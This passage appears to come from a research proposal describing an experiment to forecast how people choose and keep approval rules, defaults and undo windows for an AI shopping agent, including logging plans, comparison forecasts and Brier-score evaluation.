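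First, participants would complete a choice experiment about approval rules, prices and undo windows for the shopping agent. A random group would skip it, because answering questions about control may change how people later use the settings. The researchers would publicly register their forecasts before anyone received the agent. The forecasts would cover the share of people using each approval rule, how those shares would change over time, and each participant's probability of choosing each rule.

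Next, each participant would receive the agent with one of the three approval rules randomly assigned as the default. Everyone would have the same menu and could change the setting equally easily. If most people kept their default, that would show that the default matters more than the preferences the survey measured. The researchers could also estimate d directly.

The researchers would log the settings for at least eight weeks. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study of chatbot users, cites earlier work that recommends at least four weeks so that nonlinear changes have time to appear. The log should include both the permissions the user selects and those that take effect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found that the permissions in force were sometimes broader than those the user had chosen. Salerno and colleagues found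 that people's monitoring depends on how risky a task feels and how tired they are, so the log should also record the task and the number of prompts the user has answered that day.

After four weeks, the researchers would calibrate the model to participants' settings so far and register a second forecast. They would then give a random half of the participants a 24-hour undo window. This would test the invented travel agent example on real behavior by showing whether the window's effect, as estimated from the survey, holds after calibration. About 500 people would need to have the window for the study to distinguish reliably between forecasts of 52.4% and 46.1%.

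The choice experiment should also have to beat simpler forecasts:

| Forecast | Information it uses |
|---|---|
| Keeps the default | The assigned default, and the share of people who kept theirs in a pilot |
| Single rating | One answer about how much of the task the agent should do |
| Two earlier choices | Two decisions about real orders during a practice session |
| Language model | A short description of the participant |
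| Choice experiment | All of the participant's answers to the choice questions |

The rating could use Wheeler and colleagues' question, which has answers from 0 to 4. The forecast from two earlier choices is worth including because two past choices were enough to match written instructions in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. A language model's forecast might also be hard to beat. In an experiment that Luttmer reports, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

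To score the forecasts for individuals, the researchers could use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person kept the default and 0 if not). Lower scores are better. If 70% of people keep the default, a forecast that gives everyone a 100% chance of keeping it scores 0.30. A forecast that gives everyone a 70% chance scores 0.21, and the choice experiment should have to beat that score. If the experiment correctly identified half of the participants as 90% likely to keep the default and the other half as 50% likely, it would score 0.17.

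The researchers should score the shares separately. They should also decide in advance how to count people who stop using the agent, since many may have left because they disliked its prompts.

The choice experiment might beat the other forecasts in the first week but not in the eighth. A company could then still use it to choose the settings for a launch, but would need usage records to predict how much people delegate later. If a single rating predicted delegation as well as the choice experiment throughout, the company could ask only for that rating.
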